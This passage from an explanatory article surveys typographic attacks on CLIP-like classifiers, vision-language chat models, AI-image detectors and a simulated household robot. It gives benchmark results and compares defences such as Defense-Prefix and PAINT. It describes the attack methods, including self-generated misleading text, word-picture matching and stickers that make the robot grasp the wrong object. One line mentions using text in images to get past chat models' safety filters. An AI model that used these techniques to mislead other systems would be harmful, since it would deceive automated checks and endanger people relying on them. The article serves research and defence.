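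### Whether the attack needs multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues claimed that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. No one has refuted this so far, but mainly because no one has tested it properly. The model that Cao and colleagues trained on filtered images resists misleading labels, but it probably lacks both the ability to read and multimodal neurons, so it can't show whether the missing neurons explain its resistance. In many vulnerable transformers, researchers have found attention heads that read text, but they have not checked whether any neuron in those models responds to both a word and the thing it names.

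Models trained on labelled photographs, without captions, would make a better test, and an older case is close to a counterexample. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin, who later worked on *Dyslexify*, and several colleagues examined a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small line of text naming their source, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. The classifier was not a modern neural network and had no neuron for horses as a topic.

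Whether this counts as a typographic attack depends on the definition. The text was legible, and someone could have used it to mislead the classifier on purpose. But it didn't mention horses, and the classifier wasn't responding to its meaning. A logo or a coloured square in the same corner of the same photographs would have had the same effect. A new word, such as "zebra", would not have pushed the classifier toward any particular answer, whereas CLIP can respond sensibly to a word that nobody chose in advance.

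Writing can mislead a model that has no multimodal neurons if the training data happen to link a particular piece of writing with a class. CLIP's training data link an enormous number of words with what they name, through captions that repeat the writing in images, so an attacker can use almost any of those words. The claim in the 2021 article is plausible only for this broader kind of attack.

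## How widespread the vulnerability is

Goh and colleagues measured typographic attacks only on OpenAI's own models, with text that a program had written over the pictures. Researchers have since tested a simulated household robot and more than a hundred other models, including chat models that accept images. In some of these tests, false text almost never changes the answer, and in others it nearly always does. The researchers tested different models and also measured different things.

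### What the figures measure

Most studies report either the accuracy drop or the targeted success rate. The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on clean pictures minus its accuracy on the same pictures with false text. Goh and colleagues used the targeted success rate, though later studies differ in which pictures they count.

The list of possible answers probably matters more. If a model can choose only between the object and the written word, every error counts as a success for the attacker, and random guessing gives a 50% success rate. With 1,000 classes, the text can also make the model choose a class that is neither. A word that names something similar to the object is usually more effective than an unrelated one. The text may be handwritten on a real note, pasted in by a program, or drawn into the scene by an image generator. One test set in the November paper by Liu and colleagues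 includes neon signs, billboards and engraved metal plates.

The same model can get different scores on the same photographs. In *SCAM*, the collection of photographs of objects with handwritten notes, one of OpenAI's CLIP models (ViT-B/32) classifies 60.8% correctly. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested a defence using the same model and photographs, and its results imply a score of 66.3% without the defence. The two teams presumably worded the class descriptions differently. A gap of a few points between studies therefore means little, and a large gap may come from the test as much as from the models.

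### Photographs with handwritten notes

Goh and colleagues photographed too few mislabelled objects to estimate how often the attack succeeds. *SCAM* has enough, with 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object and 206 attack texts. Nine people took the photographs with nine different smartphones in homes, shops and streets, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase on it.

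The team made two more versions of every photograph. In the clean version, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard typeface and the original ink colour. Any difference in a model's answers between the clean and handwritten versions therefore comes from the writing.

They tested 99 models that work as CLIP does. Each model chose between two descriptions, the object and the word on the note. These are the results for six of them:

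| Model | Training data | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

RN50x4, the model whose multimodal neurons Goh and colleagues studied, labeled about two thirds of the photographs with the word on the note. The contributors chose these words without examining any model, so the attack evidently does not need carefully selected text.

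Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed text lowered it by 36. These averages include 13 models trained on comparatively small datasets, whose accuracy changed by less than two points. Those models also had the lowest accuracy on the clean task, at 73% to 91%, and probably never learned to read well. Without them, the average drop from handwriting is about 30 points.

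Nearly all studies use typed text, and the team concludes, mostly correctly, that it is a reliable stand-in for handwriting. Among the CLIP-like models with a clean accuracy above 90%, typed and handwritten text had the same effect on about 85% of the photographs. Typed text fooled a model in 95% of the cases where handwriting did, but handwriting fooled a model in only 69% of the cases where typed text did. Studies that use typed text therefore tend to overestimate how often a handwritten note would mislead a model of this kind.

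### Size, encoder and training data

Larger notes caused more errors, but the number of parameters in these models had no noticeable relation to how much accuracy they lost.

OpenAI's models with convolutional image encoders averaged 35.8% on the handwritten photographs, and those with transformers averaged 43.6%. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training objective, scored 75.8% to CLIP's 69.0% on the same data, though that comparison covers only two models of each kind. Transformers that use smaller image patches also tended to do worse, with some exceptions, perhaps because small patches make lettering easier to read.

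Training data made a larger difference. The team compared ten ViT-B/16 models that OpenCLIP's developers had trained in the same way on different datasets. The models' accuracy on the handwritten photographs ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. A model trained on pairs from a collection called CommonPool scored 88.7%, but one trained on pairs from the same collection after the developers had filtered it with one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 71.2%. This supports the earlier explanation that filtering data with CLIP passes on its sensitivity to writing to models trained on that data.

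### Chat models

Liu and colleagues name LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL among the chat models built on CLIP-like image encoders. Two 2024 papers showed that typographic attacks also work on such models. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* confirmed the attack on the leading models of the time, and *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* introduced a benchmark in which the chat model helps write the misleading text.

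*SCAM* tested twelve chat models on its photographs, asking what each one showed, with the object and the written word as the two options. All the LLaVA models tested use the same OpenAI image encoder, which by itself scores 33.9% on the handwritten photographs. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 58%, and the one with 34 billion scored 84.9%. Since the encoder was the same, the larger language model must have made better use of its output. This agrees with the evidence that CLIP's representation of a labelled object still contains information about the object.

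Replacing the encoder did not help. The team trained a small LLaVA model with a CLIP-like encoder that had scored 74.8% on the handwritten photographs. The resulting chat model scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original. Part of this gap is unrelated to the handwriting, because the new model was also worse on clean pictures. Handwriting lowered the two models' accuracy by similar amounts, 44 and 42 points. The team tried only one replacement and did no tuning, so the result shows only that an encoder's robustness does not automatically carry over to the chat model. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question did not help either.

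OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 96.8% on the handwritten photographs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored 91.1%. These results suggest that the problem was already fading in large commercial models, but the test used easily recognisable objects and unrelated words.

Tests with text written to mislead give a different picture. Lu and colleagues ran four chat models on the handwritten photographs and on a benchmark of self-generated attacks, where the text is adapted to each picture:

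| Model | Accuracy, handwritten notes | Accuracy, self-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 4.5% |

Some of the errors in the last column would have happened without the misleading text, because the questions are harder. But on a sample of 600 questions drawn equally from three benchmarks, two of these models averaged 88.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.1% on pictures with the misleading text.

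Lu and colleagues used the same sample to test what makes the text effective. Accuracy rose to 86.6% when they deleted the text or changed its meaning, but only to 64.6% when they blurred it, rotated it or changed its font. In another experiment, text unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not it fitted the picture. A sentence that appears to answer the question may therefore still mislead a chat model that isn't affected by the word "taxi" on a clock.

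Researchers have also used text in images to get past the safety filters of chat models.

### Models released in 2026

The models in the most recent tests include Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Their developers have since released stronger models. The results depend heavily on the question asked.

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, put false text on the screen in video clips. When models had to choose which of 49 labels described a clip, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer 2.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.5%. The smaller open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did so 50.3% of the time. On multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about a video and its sound, however, the two Gemini models chose the attacker's option 56.7% and 41.0% of the time,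 compared with about 10% without the added text.

One explanation is that these models recognise objects well enough to ignore a false name, but rely on an answer written in the image when the question is hard. If so, their errors come from relying on the attacker's text rather than from misperceiving the picture.

A similar pattern appears when models judge whether a picture is a photograph or the work of an image generator. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, wrote the wrong verdict, real or fake, at the top of each picture. As a control, they wrote two random words there instead. These are the shares of initially correct answers that changed on one of their two datasets:

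| Model | Picture | Wrong verdict | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Real | 32.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Generated | 45.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Real | 61.0% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Generated | 37.2% | 6.9% |

The control shows that the meaning of the text caused most of the effect. On the other dataset, the wrong verdict changed 19% to 51% of the answers.

Even without the attack, both models recognised fewer than half of the generated pictures in the first dataset, so a written verdict had little visual evidence to overcome. This may also be why larger models were no safer here. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on 200 pictures. The label "fake" changed 56.7% of the smallest model's correct answers about real photographs, but about 90% of the two larger models' answers. Among the models they tested both with and without reasoning before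 answering, the wrong verdict was more effective with reasoning in nine of twelve comparisons.

### Attacks on many pictures

Someone trying to get pictures past an automated system may need to mislead it many times, and putting the same word on every picture would look suspicious. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* examines an attacker who uses each text only once. The team attacked an OpenCLIP model by adding texts, drawn from 579 one-word class names, to 30,940 ImageNet pictures that the model had classified correctly.

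Some words worked much better than others. The team called a word highly effective if it moved more than 20% of the pictures into its own class. Goh and colleagues reached 95.4% with "trash", far above that threshold, though they attacked a different model. Pictures that the model had classified with high confidence were harder to attack.

The best way to match words with pictures was to choose a word whose text vector was already similar to the picture's. This is expected, because a similar word needs a smaller increase in score. Matching by similarity raised the success rate by 21% compared with assigning words at random. The similarities were computed with CLIP, but the matches also worked against InstructBLIP, a chat model.

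The team counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, and a word close to the picture often names something closely related. Changing the label from one dog breed to another would count as much as changing it from a dog to a pizza. Confusing similar classes could be serious for a system that reads road signs but would hardly matter for a photo album.

### A robot that picks up the label

In a robot, a wrong classification can lead to a physical action. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied this in *Not What You Asked For*, using a simulated household robot that finds an object by name, picks it up and carries it elsewhere.

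The robot's original software identifies objects with a detector that does not respond to writing. The researchers kept the detector to locate objects but added CLIP to decide which one was the target. CLIP compares each object in view with a description of the target, and if the similarity is at least 0.28, the robot marks that object as the target on its internal map. In trial runs, targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25.

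The robot is easier to mislead than a classifier that picks from a list of classes, because a sticker only has to raise a score above the robot's threshold. To fool the classifier, a label on an apple has to make the wrong class score higher than the description of the apple.

The researchers put a sticker with the target's name on a surface that the robot would pass before it reached the real object. The robot often fails without any attack, so of the simulation's 1,199 unmodified episodes they used only the 59 in which it had completed the task or failed only at the last step, when it had to put the object down. In 40 of these (67.8%), the robot picked up something other than the target. It took the sticker 37 times. In the other three cases it took a knife standing in front of the sticker, because the writing was visible behind the knife in the part of the picture that CLIP examined.

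The robot did not check the object again before grasping it. Sometimes it marked the sticker on its map, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and then returned to pick up the object. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest, but did not test, having the robot confirm a label from several angles, treat objects with printed text as doubtful, and rerun the classifier just before grasping. Rerunning the same classifier would probably give the same answer if the sticker was still in view, as it was in these episodes.

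The 67.8% counts whole tasks, while the average drop of 26 points on the handwritten photographs counts classifications, so the two are not comparable, as the researchers point out. They describe their conditions as hard for the attacker because the robot's viewing angle varied, but they placed the stickers where the robot was likely to see them clearly. Since they added CLIP themselves, the result shows what could happen to a robot built this way, not how many existing robots are vulnerable. To support the wider claim, they also misled an existing navigation system that uses CLIP.

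Chen and Ghadiyaram tested a different kind of robot control, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose one of ten tasks based on two camera pictures and a spoken instruction. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice named a different task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. When matching text also appeared in one of the camera pictures, it chose that task in 140.

### Defences outside the encoder

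Switching off the attention heads that read text, or training on pictures that contain no writing, changes the image encoder. Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix adds a token before each class name, which changes only the class descriptions.

To train the token, Azuma and Matsui used pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, each with and without a false class name typed on it. The training loss has two parts:

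$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss is low when CLIP correctly classifies the picture with the false name on it. The identity loss is low when CLIP gives the clean picture nearly the same probabilities with the token as without it. This keeps the token from distorting what the class names mean.

A common alternative is PAINT, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published in 2022. It does change the encoder, but only part of the way. The user trains a copy of CLIP on pictures with false labels and then averages the weights of the copy with those of the original:

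$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

With $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the retrained copy. Intermediate values are meant to keep most of what the original could do. Azuma and Matsui ran PAINT with $\alpha=0.35$, and compared both methods with Materzyńska and colleagues' projection. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Typed false labels | Photographs with false labels |
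|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Defense-Prefix lost the least accuracy on ordinary pictures, 0.6 points, and did best on the photographs, while PAINT did best on typed labels. Both methods were trained on typed labels, so PAINT may have adapted more closely to their appearance. Azuma and Matsui ran the competing methods themselves, and PAINT's results might have been different with another value of $\alpha$.

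Because the token belongs to the text side, it also works in other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. In an object detector built on CLIP, the token raised a standard accuracy score by 16 points on pictures with false labels and left the score on clean pictures almost unchanged. Users can keep using image vectors they have already computed. But the method can't protect linear probes, which don't use the text encoder.

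It also does not fit chat models, which answer in sentences. For these, Lu and colleagues propose changing the picture before the model answers. Their program finds text that might affect the answer, makes two copies of the picture, and replaces the text in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, the program accepts that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original picture. Across four chat models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and spoiled about 1% or less of the correct answers.

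The agreement check is meant to protect questions that require reading. If someone asks what a sign says, the two copies will usually produce different answers, and the program falls back on the original. The protection is incomplete, as Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its score on ordinary reading tasks with the defence on.
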